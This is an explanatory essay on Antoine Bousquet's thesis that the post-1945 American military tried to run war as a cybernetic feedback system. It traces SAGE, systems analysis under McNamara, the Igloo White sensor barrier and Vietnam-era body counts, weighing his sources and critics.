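# Antoine Bousquet on cybernetics and command and control in the American military

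## Bousquet's argument and the ideas behind it

Antoine Bousquet is a political scientist who works on war and technology. According to the Swedish Defence University's profile *He wants to bridge war studies and strategic thinking* (2022), he has taught there since 2021, after fourteen years at the University of London. His best-known argument is that after 1945 the American armed forces tried to run war as a self-regulating information system. Reports from the field would show how far events had strayed from the plan, computers would work out the correction, and new orders would close the gap. The idea belongs to cybernetics, the science of control and communication that emerged in the 1940s, which studies how systems steer themselves using information about their own results. Bousquet argues that Vietnam exposed the flaws of the attempt.

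Bousquet first made the case at length in his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *The Scientific Way of Warfare* (2007). *Cyberneticizing the American war machine* (2008), an article in Cold War History, covers the Cold War and Vietnam, as does the thesis's sixth chapter. *Chaoplexic warfare or the future of military organization* (2008), in International Affairs, summarizes the whole argument and takes it up to the Pentagon doctrines of the 2000s. The thesis became a book, *The Scientific Way of Warfare*, in 2009. Its second edition is thoroughly reworked, as the defence website Wavell Room noted in its 2022 review.

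### Why an army would copy a machine

Bousquet starts from every commander's problem of keeping order in battle. Fighting pulls formations apart, and the side that keeps its order while the enemy loses his nearly always wins. Governments have a version of the same problem, since they use force to get a result and need some idea of what it will do. Bousquet quotes the military historian Martin van Creveld, who called the history of command "an endless quest for certainty". From the seventeenth century onwards, the natural sciences were very good at finding certainty, and soldiers borrowed from them. Bousquet argues that they borrowed much more than weapons. Each period had a leading science and a machine that represented it, and armies used that machine as a model for organising men and equipment.

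He distinguishes four such patterns, or regimes. Mechanistic warfare was modelled on the clock. Frederick the Great's Prussian infantry drilled until it could perform a sequence of movements that its commanders had fixed beforehand, but it had no means of responding to what the enemy did. Thermodynamic warfare was modelled on the engine and put ever more energy into battle, from the national feeling of conscripts to motor transport and high explosive, and finally the atomic bomb. Cybernetic warfare, the Cold War regime, was modelled on the computer and was meant to be predictable and centrally controlled through feedback and quantitative analysis. Bousquet calls the latest regime chaoplexic, after chaos theory and complexity science. Its model is the network, and it favours decentralized forces that can work under uncertainty.

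In Bousquet's account, control does not loosen steadily from one regime to the next. Industrial battle was so confused that the German army, for example, left many tactical decisions to junior leaders. Cybernetic warfare then revived the older dream of complete predictability, this time with the computer, a far more capable machine than the clock. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024), Bousquet also said that the regimes "overlay one another", and pointed to Ukraine, where trenches and heavy artillery share the field with drone swarms. He had already argued in his thesis that a new machine metaphor need not completely replace the earlier ones. For that reason he chose not to treat the four metaphors as paradigms in the sense used by Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that successive world-views are incommensurable.

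Bousquet is cautious, perhaps too cautious, about how closely he ties science to military practice. He borrows the term "resonance" from Ilya Prigogine and Isabelle Stengers, who used it for two bodies of thought that amplify each other without either having to come first. The term lets him avoid claiming that technology dictates how armies fight, but it also makes his own claim hard to test. For example, he reads Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of friction and chance in war, as a thermodynamic thinker, yet Clausewitz died in 1831, about a decade before physicists worked out the conservation of energy. Their work could not have influenced him, but it could still resonate with his. Bousquet's case for the cybernetic regime is stronger, because cybernetics itself grew out of a weapons problem.

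### From anti-aircraft fire to the feedback loop

By the Second World War, bombers flew so high and fast that a gunner who aimed directly at one would miss, because it would have moved on before the shell arrived. Traditional ballistics offered little help because its printed tables, which gave the elevation for a particular gun, shell and range, assumed a stationary target. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, set out to predict where the aircraft would be by estimating its future course statistically from whatever information the defenders had about its position and motion. Radar would supply that information, and the estimate would determine where the gun was aimed. After a miss, the crew would adjust the aim and fire again.

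Wiener saw that this cycle applied beyond gunnery. A device acts, senses the result, compares the result with its goal and uses the difference to choose its next act. This is called negative feedback because the correction works against the error. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Wiener named the new science cybernetics after the Greek word for a steersman, who uses a rudder to correct a ship's course in the same way.

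In the thesis Bousquet illustrates the loop with Nike, an American anti-aircraft missile system that grew out of wartime research into defence against jets. It works as follows:

1. Radar stations on the ground track both the missile and the target aircraft.
2. They feed the data to a computer, which calculates the best course to an interception.
3. The missile corrects its flight to match.
4. The radars pick up the new positions, including any change in the aircraft's path, and the computer calculates again.
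5. At the point of closest approach the computer sends a "burst command" and the missile explodes.

In the Nike missile system, the radar is the sensor, the computer is the processor and the missile's flight is the output. Wiener's gun crew could correct their aim only between shots, whereas Nike corrected the missile's course in flight. The missile's course determines what the radar registers, and the radar's data in turn determine the course, so cause and effect are circular. Clockwork cannot adjust itself this way because it only runs through the motions its maker built into it.

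Nike also shows how much the method requires. Someone outside the loop has chosen the goal, and that goal reduces to one distance, between missile and aircraft, which radar can measure repeatedly while there is still time to act. Much of Bousquet's case against cybernetic warfare depends on whether a war has any quantity that can be measured this way.

### Information as the opposite of disorder

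Information passes round the loop, and theorists of the 1940s gave the word a narrow technical sense. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, wanted to measure how reliably a channel could carry messages, whatever they were about. His unit, the bit, is a choice between two equally likely alternatives. If a bomber is equally likely to be in any of eight sectors, a report that names the sector carries three bits, because three yes-or-no questions would be enough to find it (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). When the alternatives are not equally likely, the average number of bits per message is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each alternative. H is highest when the receiver is least able to predict the message.

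Physicists already had a formula of the same shape for entropy, the measure of disorder in a physical system, and Shannon treated the two as alike. Wiener and the physicist Léon Brillouin then reversed the sign. Shannon's quantity describes the uncertainty that exists before a report arrives, while theirs describes the uncertainty the report removes. The message about the bomber, for example, reduces eight possibilities to one. Information then becomes negative entropy, or "negentropy", a measure of how organized a system is. Wiener based a picture of nature on this reversal. In it, the universe as a whole runs down into disorder, but living bodies and self-correcting machines resist this disorder for a time, in their own small area, by taking in information and adjusting to it, as a body does when it keeps its temperature steady.

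If disorder is a lack of information, then sensors, radios and computers can resolve the confusion of battle by supplying the missing information. This assumption appealed to the military, and Bousquet argues that cybernetic warfare rests on it.

However, it rests on a changed meaning of the word "information". Shannon's colleague Warren Weaver warned that information in the new sense "must not be confused with meaning", and a false report can carry as many bits as a true one. In the abstract of his Cold War History article, Bousquet lists neglect of the risks of inaccurate information and of overload as one of several faults. The risk of inaccuracy is easy to overlook once more information is defined as more order. Wiener himself refused any association with the military after the war, and he was reluctant to give the cybernetics of society the same scientific standing as that of machines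 and organisms.

### From command to command and control

After 1945 American officers increasingly spoke of "command and control" where their predecessors had said "command". Bousquet thinks the extra word matters, drawing on Gene Rochlin, a scholar of computerized organizations. Command, as Rochlin describes it, was an open process. The commander laid out the battle, gave instructions, provided for the contingencies he could foresee and ordered the attack, after which he could do very little. Control is a closed process in which reports come back, the staff analyses them, the commander changes the orders, and the cycle repeats. "The difference is that control is continuous," as Bousquet put it in the Swedish Defence University's *How scientific ideas are reflected in practices of war*.

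The contrast is slightly overstated. In a passage Bousquet quotes, Van Creveld argues that the telegraph and the railway had largely turned war into the management of complex systems well before computers. The control loop therefore closed gradually, and the Cold War added speed, reach and the expectation that headquarters would use both.

Bousquet gives several reasons why the American military's closed loop was controlled from the top, although a closed loop need not be. The first is that central control needs fewer lines of communication. Van Creveld observed that as an army becomes more specialized, its need for information grows much faster than its number of specialities, because each has to coordinate with all the others. Ten branches make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, but twenty branches that report to a single headquarters need only twenty lines. Having fewer lines mattered because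 early equipment could carry and process little information, and early computers were too bulky to take into the field. The second reason is that governments wanted very tight control over the use of nuclear weapons, and jet bombers left little time to detect and answer an attack. SAGE, the first computerized command and control system, was a response to that pressure.

Paul Edwards, a historian of computing whom Bousquet follows closely, described the outcome as a "nested hierarchy of cybernetic devices". Guns, aircraft and computers were at the bottom, battalions and carriers were higher up, and whole services were above them. Each level took directives from the level above, ran its own loop with some autonomy and reported back on its performance. In this picture, a battalion relates to its headquarters roughly as the Nike missile relates to its computer.

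### The closed world and Bousquet's sources

Edwards also named the outlook in which such a hierarchy made sense, calling it the "closed world". In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, Edwards (1995) explains that the term comes from Shakespeare criticism. Sherman Hawkins had used it for plays set in one bounded place, such as a castle or a walled city, where people struggle to get in or out and the typical action is a siege. Edwards applied it to the Cold War, in which the entire globe became the single scene of a struggle between capitalism and communism. Computers were working parts of air defence and satellite surveillance, but they also symbolised "total oversight" of the globe and served as evidence that complex and frightening problems had technical solutions.

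Bousquet adopts both of these ideas, the computer as tool and the computer as metaphor. He quotes Edwards's summary of the closed world as "a chaotic and dangerous space rendered orderly and controllable" by reason and technology. He then uses a more technical kind of closure, in which an engineer modelling a system draws a boundary around it and assumes that nothing important lies outside. This assumption is reasonable for a missile and an aircraft. Planners who applied the engineer's methods to war made the same assumption, and could run a scenario repeatedly in the belief that they had included every factor and weighted each correctly.

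Bousquet takes the idea of "technowar" from James Gibson, who wrote a critical history of the Vietnam War. The term describes war as a production system that managers can run rationally, measuring success in numbers. Bousquet's standard for judging armies comes from van Creveld, who argues that they have always dealt with uncertainty by either centralizing or decentralizing, and have generally done better when they leaned towards decentralizing. Christopher Coker, Bousquet's supervisor, had matched the clock, the steam engine and the computer to three ages of war, and Bousquet added the network to this scheme.

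Bousquet's history of the American military is largely a synthesis of other people's research. About a third of the 79 notes to the Cold War History article cite Edwards, Gibson or van Creveld. Edwards relies on both Gibson and van Creveld for his account of Vietnam, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems. Bousquet's factual claims are usually only as reliable as the books he takes them from.

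Bousquet confines himself to the United States because it adopted computers most eagerly and because Soviet secrecy limits what a scholar can read about the other side. Without a second case, it is hard to say how much of the centralization came from cybernetic ideas. Some of it may have come from the short warning times of the nuclear age, or from an American military tradition that has emphasized engineering and logistics since the founding of West Point in 1802, both of which the thesis discusses. Bousquet would answer that ideas, machines and circumstances shaped one another and that he never meant to isolate a single cause.

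Bousquet rejects the idea that science always centralises control when it enters military thinking, calling it "seductive but reductive". Here he breaks with critics he draws on, such as Edwards and Gibson, whose work might lead a reader to that conclusion. Soldiers have also used chaos theory and complexity science to argue for decentralising control.

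## Air defence computers and systems analysis in the Cold War

Nuclear weapons strongly encouraged centralized command, though science may not always do so, because a mistaken or unauthorized launch could start a war that neither side would survive. Warning time, already short with jet bombers, shrank further when the intercontinental missile was introduced in 1957. Bousquet quotes the view, from a winter 1956–57 article in Air University Quarterly Review, that "only a machine with vast memory and instant response" could find a counter-strategy in time.

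### From radar echo to interceptor

Within a year the Air Force announced such a machine. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, divided the country into sectors, each with a computer in a "direction centre". In *Sage*, three of the system's engineers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, describe the Boston sector as typical. It stretched from Maine to Connecticut and hundreds of miles out to sea.

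If an unknown aircraft approached Boston over the Atlantic, a search radar would detect it and send its position down a telephone line in digital form. The computer converted the reports from all the radars to one set of coordinates, then calculated the aircraft's track and speed. It generated a new picture for the operators' screens every two and a half seconds. An operator could point a light gun, a hand-held sensor, at the blip to request more information. The light gun also let operators give an aircraft an identification number, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. The staff used flight plans to help decide whether the aircraft was friendly. If it was not, they committed an interceptor fighter or a missile, and the computer sent it guidance, which it kept correcting from new radar reports, as with Nike. If the intruder left the sector, the computer passed its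 track to the next centre.

SAGE had to produce results while the aircraft it was tracking were still in the air, whereas most computers of the time worked through a batch of jobs and printed the results later. It was only "semi-automatic" because, as Everett and colleagues explain, identifying aircraft and committing weapons needed human judgment. More than a hundred Air Force personnel worked in each centre. They still decided whether to shoot, but they relied on information that the computer had already filtered.

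### An expensive system with few targets

The Air Force never built the whole network. According to *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, Volmar's (2019) history of American air defence systems, planners in December 1955 expected 46 direction centres for $1.161 billion, but the Air Force got 22. Volmar puts the project's cost at about $11 billion. Bousquet gives a range of $8 billion to $12 billion, more than the Manhattan Project cost, and the Computer History Museum (2017) gives $8 billion in 1964 dollars.

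By the time the last SAGE centre opened in 1963, five others had closed. The Soviet Union had put its money into missiles instead of a large fleet of long-range bombers. SAGE could not stop missiles, now the main threat, and its centres were easy for them to destroy, so Volmar calls the system "doubly irrelevant". Six centres kept watch for bombers into the early 1980s, so SAGE still had some use, but its effectiveness even against bombers is doubtful. Edwards, whom Volmar quotes, judged that an enemy could easily have jammed it and that testers had fudged the combat trials to hide its flaws.

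SAGE was much more successful as a source of technology. Its engineers pioneered the interactive screen and the use of telephone lines to carry computer data, and airlines' reservation systems drew on their work. Bousquet, following Edwards, thinks SAGE mattered most as a symbol, because the idea of automated control later shaped the American forces. Volmar is wary of this kind of verdict. The Air Force did not pay for SAGE to create a computer industry, and the industry's later success does not show whether SAGE could have defended the country.

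Volmar also complicates Bousquet's account of how SAGE came about, which presents the computer as the clear technical answer to shorter warning times. In 1963 Norman Kristy, an analyst at RAND, the research organization that the Air Force had created, reported a common view that SAGE "was designed backward". The Massachusetts Institute of Technology already had a digital computer, Whirlwind, which had begun as a flight simulator and was "looking for a job", and air defence happened to need a computer. Volmar's title refers to the "garbage can" model of organizations, in which problems and solutions arise independently and officials match whichever ones are available. He adds that the term "command and control" did not yet exist when the Air Force took up the project.

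If Volmar is right, the Air Force did not build SAGE to carry out a cybernetic doctrine. That does not contradict Bousquet, who never claims that the doctrine came first. If officers learned to think of command as a loop by using SAGE, that would fit his idea of resonance rather well. But Volmar's evidence suggests that Bousquet leaves too little room for accident and bureaucratic politics.

SAGE's most ambitious successor was the World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS), which dates from 1962. It began with Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force, and gradually linked American forces around the world, partly by satellite. A newer system replaced it in 1996. Bousquet sees WWMCCS as closing the cybernetic loop around the planet. However, Volmar calls Edwards's brief description of WWMCCS "completely inaccurate" and argues that the nuclear command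 systems of the period were separate projects that never fitted together. The neat hierarchy of loops that Bousquet takes from Edwards probably describes the planners' aims better than the systems they had.

### From counting sinkings to modelling future wars

SAGE could calculate an interception, but to decide questions such as how many interceptors to buy, the services turned to analysts, whose methods came from operations research. This was the use of mathematics and statistics to improve existing military operations, and the British pioneered it in the late 1930s. During the Second World War, researchers advised the crews of anti-submarine aircraft to set their depth charges to explode nearer the surface. Successful attacks rose so sharply that the Germans thought the British had a new explosive. Researchers also noticed that large convoys lost a smaller percentage of their ships than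 small convoys. If an attack sinks four ships, a convoy of forty loses 10 per cent and a convoy of eighty loses 5 per cent.

The method suited the air and the sea because operations there were repetitive. Aircraft dropped the same kind of charge on the same kind of target many times, so a researcher could change one setting and count the results. The surroundings were also simpler and more uniform than on land, where hills, towns and civilians make each fight different. Bousquet, drawing on van Creveld, adds that bombers often flew too high for their crews to see the target, so staffs planned raids days ahead and coordinated them with escorts and measures against enemy radar. The defenders had their own radar network, and the contest became one of attrition between two technical systems, which statistics could describe well.

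After the war, operations research developed into systems analysis, which compares possible future weapons and plans by their modelled cost and effect. Weapons now took years to develop, and their parts had to work together from the start, so the services had to choose between designs long before they could try them. The main safeguard of the wartime method had been that researchers could check their advice against results. Bad advice about depth charges, for example, would soon have shown in the number of sinkings. Systems analysis owed much to the idea of feedback but had little of it, because analysts were often comparing unbuilt weapons for a hypothetical war.

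RAND was the home of the new method. Ed Paxson, its leading practitioner there, dreamed of putting an entire bombing campaign into a single equation, including the weight of the bombs, the fighter escort, the refuelling and the weather. Models like this grow very quickly. Bousquet gives an example from the military historian I. B. Holley in which analysts compare bombers on ten variables. With two options for each variable there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With four options there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. At one second per combination, the first set would take 17 minutes to work through and the second about 12 days. (Bousquet's thesis says that the number of systems rose "by only four", but that would make six options and more than 60 million combinations. His total of over a million fits a rise *to* four.)

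Only a computer could handle that many cases, but it needed a figure for every quantity in the model, and many of the figures for nuclear war were guesses.

### Data from imaginary battles

RAND's analysts also built war games on the same kind of model. COW, one of the earliest, dates from the early 1950s and had twenty states interacting through a mathematical model of international relations. According to an Army directory, the game had "grossly unrealistic features" but showed that scientific modelling could in principle be applied to politics.

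Games soon became a source of data as well as a way to test plans. One wargamer explained that as the Second World War and Korea receded, "an ability to generate synthetic battlefield facts" would become more important. Analysts could then feed these facts into further models, but the facts depended on the assumptions built into the games. If, for example, a designer guessed that defenders would shoot down half of all bombers, a thousand runs of the game could show in detail what losses would follow, but not whether the guess was right. Another analyst who used those results as data would be treating the guess as an observation.

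Bousquet, citing the writer Manuel De Landa, reports that human players in RAND's war games persistently refused to cross the nuclear threshold. Their refusals may have been the most realistic part of the games, but the designers replaced the players with programs that played the United States and the Soviet Union.

### McNamara's Pentagon

Systems analysis reached the top of the Pentagon in 1961, when Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense. He had analysed bombing operations for the Air Force during the Second World War and then applied similar methods at Ford. He brought in a group of former RAND analysts and in 1962 introduced the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS), under which officials compared programmes from different services by cost and effectiveness and funded them accordingly. *How Much Is Enough?* (Enthoven and Smith, 1971) covers the system's history and controversies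 in detail.

Charles Hitch, the former RAND economist who ran the system, explained its logic by comparison with business. A firm can subtract its costs from its revenue because both are in dollars. Security and money have no common unit, so a defence analyst has to fix one and look for either the most effective force for a given budget or the cheapest force for a given objective. The calculation cannot determine that budget or objective, so someone has to choose it first.

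PPBS also moved power from the services to the Secretary's office. According to an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the methods of systems analysis had been "tools in the hands of soldiers" when the Air Force pioneered them. But RAND had taught short courses in systems analysis to senior officers in the 1950s, and under McNamara the services set up their own analysis departments, whose reports supported what the services already wanted.

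### Bousquet's criticisms and the analysts' replies

Bousquet thinks this way of planning distorted the American understanding of war. His most basic objection is that models leave out whatever cannot be quantified, including courage and determination. He also objects that models concealed guesswork. Klaus Knorr, a Princeton academic whom he quotes, listed the uncertainties that analysts tended to neglect. Knorr thought the enemy's response was especially important because it could cancel the advantage a new weapon was meant to bring.

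The analysts knew much of this. Alain Enthoven, who headed systems analysis under McNamara, wrote that analysis cannot be objective in the sense of being value-free. He thought the analyst's job was to show policymakers exactly where value judgments entered, so that they could make their own. Hitch told his fellow operations researchers in 1960 that in most of their attempts to find the best solution, they were "kidding our customers or ourselves or both". RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* similarly warns that asking good questions matters more than calculating, and that analysts tend to forget this because they spend most of their time on the calculations.

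Enthoven's reply answers the charge of hidden assumptions well, provided that the policymaker reads the assumptions and has time to question them. It is less convincing about factors the model omits, because a policymaker cannot easily weigh a factor the analysis never mentions. Defenders of the method also pointed out that people who rely on intuition face the same uncertainties, which is true, and that a general's intuition does not come with a list of its assumptions.

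Bousquet's charge that analysts devalued combat experience is less convincing for nuclear war. He quotes Enthoven telling a general, "I have fought as many nuclear wars as you have." The remark was arrogant but correct, since neither had fought any. The charge is more convincing for conventional war, where officers had relevant experience and analysts applied the same methods.

The political misuse of numbers is harder to defend. McNamara demanded scientific justification when the Air Force asked for more nuclear weapons, and the services learned to produce it. Albert Wohlstetter, a senior RAND analyst, lamented that numbers were available to "people of bad faith" as well as those of good faith. Enthoven's standard does little to prevent this, because both sides can list their assumptions and still choose the ones that give the answer they want.

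Quantitative models sometimes produced results that disappointed the Pentagon and undermined the dream of control that Bousquet says such models encouraged. The Damage Limiting Study examined whether the United States could limit the harm from a Soviet missile and bomber attack. It found that neither air defence nor civil defence would make this feasible, and the strategy was dropped.

### Did the later ideas grow out of the earlier ones?

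That study appears in the notes to an article in Cold War History by Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, who cites Bousquet's work several times. Lawson's subject is the nonlinear view of war, in which effects are out of proportion to their causes. Bousquet places this view in the chaoplexic regime, which he describes as promising a decisive break with cybernetic warfare. Lawson argues that the view evolved from Cold War systems science and was "not a radical break". In his account, officers had always been ambivalent about that science, which already contained the beginnings of nonlinear thinking. His sources include Hitch's papers on uncertainty and a 1948 essay on complexity by Warren Weaver, who also warned against confusing information with meaning. In a talk titled *Systems, Complexity & Networks in U.S. Military Thought*, Lawson (2019) again traced later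 ideas of war as a complex system to systems science.

Lawson's argument weakens Bousquet's contrast between the two regimes as a history of ideas. Bousquet himself acknowledges in footnotes that operations research used probabilistic models and that some early cyberneticists studied self-organization. The contrast is much stronger as an account of two ways of running an army, because Pentagon officials could accept that war was uncertain without giving up control. Hitch, for example, could doubt his own calculations and still run a budget system that shifted decisions towards the Secretary of Defense.

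## Vietnam and the electronic battlefield

In October 1969, General William Westmoreland told the Association of the United States Army that the country could have an automated battlefield within ten years. Sensors and computers would find and track enemy forces almost instantly, and he looked forward to "battlefields on which we can destroy anything we can locate". Bousquet quotes the speech to illustrate the height of confidence in cybernetic warfare. Westmoreland had stopped commanding American forces in Vietnam in 1968, although Bousquet describes him as their commander. *The role of the U.S. Army in today's world* (1969), a lecture Westmoreland gave in April 1969, gives his new title, Army Chief of Staff.

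Westmoreland's speech was a little more cautious than Bousquet's quotation suggests. In the version printed as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he still expects "a continuing need for highly mobile forces", though part of their job would be to manoeuvre the enemy into becoming a good target for firepower.

### Wiring the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Part of this electronic battlefield already existed in Laos. North Vietnam sent troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the Laotian jungle. Because Laos was neutral, the United States could not send large ground forces there to stop them. By 1966 McNamara had also lost faith in bombing North Vietnam itself. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), he asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon, whether a barrier would work better. They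 proposed placing mines and battery-powered sensors along the trail and using aircraft to attack whatever the sensors found. The Joint Chiefs and the commanders in the Pacific, including Westmoreland, opposed the barrier. Westmoreland later argued that even an electronic barrier would be unreliable unless troops guarded it.

McNamara went ahead, and the system, Igloo White, began operating in late 1967. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* lists its three parts as the sensors, the aircraft that relayed their signals and a surveillance centre. Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings. Some were microphones that hung in the trees by their parachutes. Others stuck in the ground like darts and registered vibration, with only an antenna that looked like a weed showing. Their signals were too weak to reach the centre, at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so the relay aircraft circled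 day and night.

The centre's computers held a map of the known trail and the position of every sensor. The order in which the sensors went off showed which way a convoy was heading, and the time between signals gave its speed. Trucks that took twelve minutes to cover two miles, for example, were moving at ten miles an hour and would reach a point five miles further on in half an hour. Attack aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes. They scattered bombs over an area because, as an Air Force general explained in 1971, the sensors could not determine each truck's exact location.

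Igloo White resembles the Nike missile system, except that Nike's radar continuously measured the gap between missile and target. The sensors in Laos could detect trucks and record explosions, but they could not show how many trucks the bombs had destroyed. The Air Force relied mostly on aircrews' reports for that, so it had no reliable measurement of the error it was trying to correct.

Bousquet agrees with Edwards that Igloo White was a small version of the whole American approach to Vietnam, which was centralized, computerized and automated. In practice, Igloo White was less centralized. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, reports that by 1970 the surveillance centre controlled strike aircraft in only one operation, Commando Bolt, which used sensor timings to attack convoys at night. General Alton Slay, a senior Air Force operations officer, doubted that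 anyone could prove "we killed a single truck" with it. The most effective weapon against trucks was the AC-130 gunship, a slow, heavily armed aircraft whose crew mostly found targets with their own sensors. One former commander of the surveillance centre called it "nice to have" but not essential.

The cost is also uncertain. Bousquet puts it at nearly $1 billion a year. Nalty puts the equipment, guided bombs and aircraft modifications at just over $2 billion, with running costs of about $200 million a year. Together, these average roughly $630 million a year over five years. Nalty's total does not appear to include all the costs of the air strikes, which might explain the difference.

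### How many trucks?

Bousquet reports that the Air Force said it had destroyed more trucks in 1970 than North Vietnam was thought to own, and claimed a 90 per cent success rate against equipment on the trail. Searchers identified far fewer wrecks. The official records largely support his account, although he simplifies both claims.

The largest truck claim covers the dry season from October 1970 to April 1971, when Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, reported 20,926 trucks destroyed or damaged. Its analysts thought about 3,375 trucks were working in southern Laos at any one time, so the claim amounted to hitting the entire fleet six times. A Senate staff report of April 1971 stated that the past year's total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam.

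A later recount gave 11,009 trucks destroyed and 8,208 damaged. The damage figure means very little, because a gunship crew could count a truck as damaged if they hit it and did not see it move again, but drivers usually abandoned their trucks under attack and came back when the aircraft had gone. Some crews filmed their attacks, and interpreters who studied the tapes could confirm no more than half the reported hits.

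The claims of trucks destroyed are harder to dismiss. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported, and thought them a reasonable basis for discussion. The match is weak evidence, though. Nalty points out that North Vietnam could have ordered more trucks in 1971 because it was preparing an offensive, regardless of how many it had lost the year before.

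The 90 per cent figure has a similar problem. Seventh Air Force reported that only 11.7 per cent of the 60,158 tons of cargo that entered Laos that season got through. The other 88.3 per cent included supplies that the North Vietnamese had used up on the way as well as those that bombs had destroyed. Nobody had weighed any of it. The analysts multiplied the number of trucks the sensors detected by a standard load, then subtracted a standard amount for each reported success. By the following season they were using roughly these values:

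| Item | Tons |
|---|---|
| Truck entering Laos on dry roads | +4 |
| Moving southbound truck destroyed | −3 |
| Moving southbound truck damaged | −1 |
| Explosion seen at a storage area | −0.5 |

Suppose 100 trucks bring in 400 tons. If crews report 60 trucks destroyed, 40 damaged and 200 explosions, the analysts subtract 320 tons and conclude that 20 per cent got through. If only half of those reports are true, they should have subtracted only 160 tons, and 60 per cent got through. Any trucks on roads without sensors make the estimate even less accurate.

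Other estimates differed widely. General William Momyer, a former head of Seventh Air Force who considered the 1970–71 campaign a success, believed that about a quarter of the cargo had arrived. Thomas Thayer, who had run the analysis of the war for a Pentagon research agency, estimated that more than two-thirds of trail cargo reached the battlefield. Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968–69 thought air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's supplies, nearly the reverse of the later official claim. The estimates cover different periods, but that cannot easily explain the differences.

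### What the sensors missed

The North Vietnamese knew about the sensors. They destroyed some, drove animals along the trail to set off others, and hung buckets of urine in trees to mislead the ones that detected people by smell. A thermostat does not normally face such deliberate deception. Wiener's bomber pilot could dodge, but he could not easily make the radar show a second bomber.

Ignorance of the roads probably mattered more than deception. Sensors could detect traffic only on routes that had already been found, and work crews were building a mile or two of new road a day, much of it under jungle canopy. When North Vietnam invaded the South on 30 March 1972, it used tanks that had come down the trail undetected by the sensors. An Air Force analyst, C. V. Sturdevant, told his commander that the staff should have recognized that the system covered only known roads.

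Bousquet treats the invasion as evidence against the claimed success rate, and it is good evidence because Seventh Air Force had forecast that the previous season's losses would severely limit the enemy's attacks. But the bombing may still have achieved something. Herman Gilster, a wartime Air Force analyst, later suggested that North Vietnam may have attacked because its stocks in the South were running down. The North could also save up supplies for years, since it could choose when to fight. Nalty concludes that the campaign only inconvenienced the enemy, but adds that the United States lost far fewer aircraft and aircrew in it than in the earlier bombing of the North.

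### Too many reports, and the wrong ones

Bousquet's explanation of the wider failure, beyond the single campaign of Igloo White, begins with headquarters. Using van Creveld's figures, he notes that American forces in Vietnam had one radio for every 4.5 soldiers, compared with one for every 38.6 in the Second World War. Communications gear made up a third of the major equipment the Americans brought into the country.

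More radios let units send more reports, and a more specialized army needed more reports to coordinate its work. With n specialities there are n(n−1)/2 pairs to coordinate, or 190 for twenty specialities. A single headquarters needs fewer lines of communication, but it must handle the business of all 190 pairs. The army in Vietnam also had layers of headquarters, and intelligence about the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas in the South, often arrived too late to use. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor, called the demand for information a "bottomless pit".

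Much of the incoming information was also wrong. The war had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so the Army relied heavily on the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported. Body counts were typical of what Gibson (2000), in *The Perfect War*, calls technowar, in which officials manage war as a production system. Infantry units were under pressure to meet targets for enemy casualties, and their reports became wildly inflated. Unlike radar data, the counts came from officers whose careers depended on them, which made them less reliable. Higher counts also made the strategy appear more successful.

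The Army's Hamlet Evaluation System turned American advisers' observations of village life into computer-readable data, which analysts used to track security and development across South Vietnam. In *Sensing, Territory, Population*, Belcher calls the advisers "embodied sensors". The format suited comparison across many villages, but an adviser would have had difficulty recording doubts about his own judgment in it.

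Bousquet, again following Gibson, reports that collection departments in the intelligence agencies measured their progress by the amount of information they gathered or the hours of radio traffic they recorded. Interpretation, which is much harder to measure, got less money. One senior member of the National Security Council staff estimated that 95 per cent of the American intelligence effort went to collection and 5 per cent to analysis and production. That estimate fits Weaver's warning about confusing information with meaning, since an hour of recorded radio traffic counted as progress whether or not anyone learned anything from it.

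Enthoven, McNamara's chief systems analyst, eventually reached a similar view. He said that people assume an information system will give them the information they want, when there are "huge amounts of misinformation and wrong information". Van Creveld thought that pressure from the top for more figures had caused much of the inaccuracy.

### Bombing as a message

Even accurate reports would not have shown how much punishment North Vietnam was willing to take. The bombing of the North, which began in March 1965, depended on a guess about this. The US government raised and lowered the level of force to send signals to Hanoi. Each increase was meant to show that continuing the war would bring more destruction, and each pause gave Hanoi a chance to negotiate. Henry Kissinger, later Richard Nixon's national security adviser, described the problem of limited war as how "to apply graduated amounts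 of destruction for limited objectives".

The idea of using bombing to bargain came from nuclear strategy. Theorists had looked for ways to use a few nuclear weapons as bargaining chips, but nobody could guarantee that such a war would stay limited. Conventional bombing seemed to offer the same kind of bargaining with less danger. The reasoning, which drew on game theory, assumed that Hanoi would weigh losses and gains much as Washington would, and would stop fighting once the expected losses exceeded the value of winning.

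American planners could estimate the damage from a raid, but they had no comparable way to measure how much the North's leaders valued a united Vietnam. If unification mattered more to those leaders than any damage the United States was prepared to inflict, gradual escalation would only give the North time to adapt. Bousquet argues that the planners had modelled an opponent who thought as they did. In Gibson's words, the enemy became "a mirror image of ourselves", only with less industry and therefore bound to lose.

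The planners' calculation also had the fault Bousquet finds in closed systems, because it left out the losses borne by North Vietnam's allies. Those allies, chiefly the Soviet Union and China, supplied the trucks and weapons, so destroying this equipment hurt Hanoi less than an estimate of its own resources would suggest.

Bousquet illustrates the mistake with a story from Colonel Harry Summers. When Nixon took office in 1969, officials supposedly fed a Pentagon computer the populations, industrial output and armed forces of the United States and North Vietnam and asked when the United States would win. The computer answered that the United States had won in 1964. The story is probably a joke, so it shows what some officers thought of the analysts but is not evidence of how the Pentagon used its computers.

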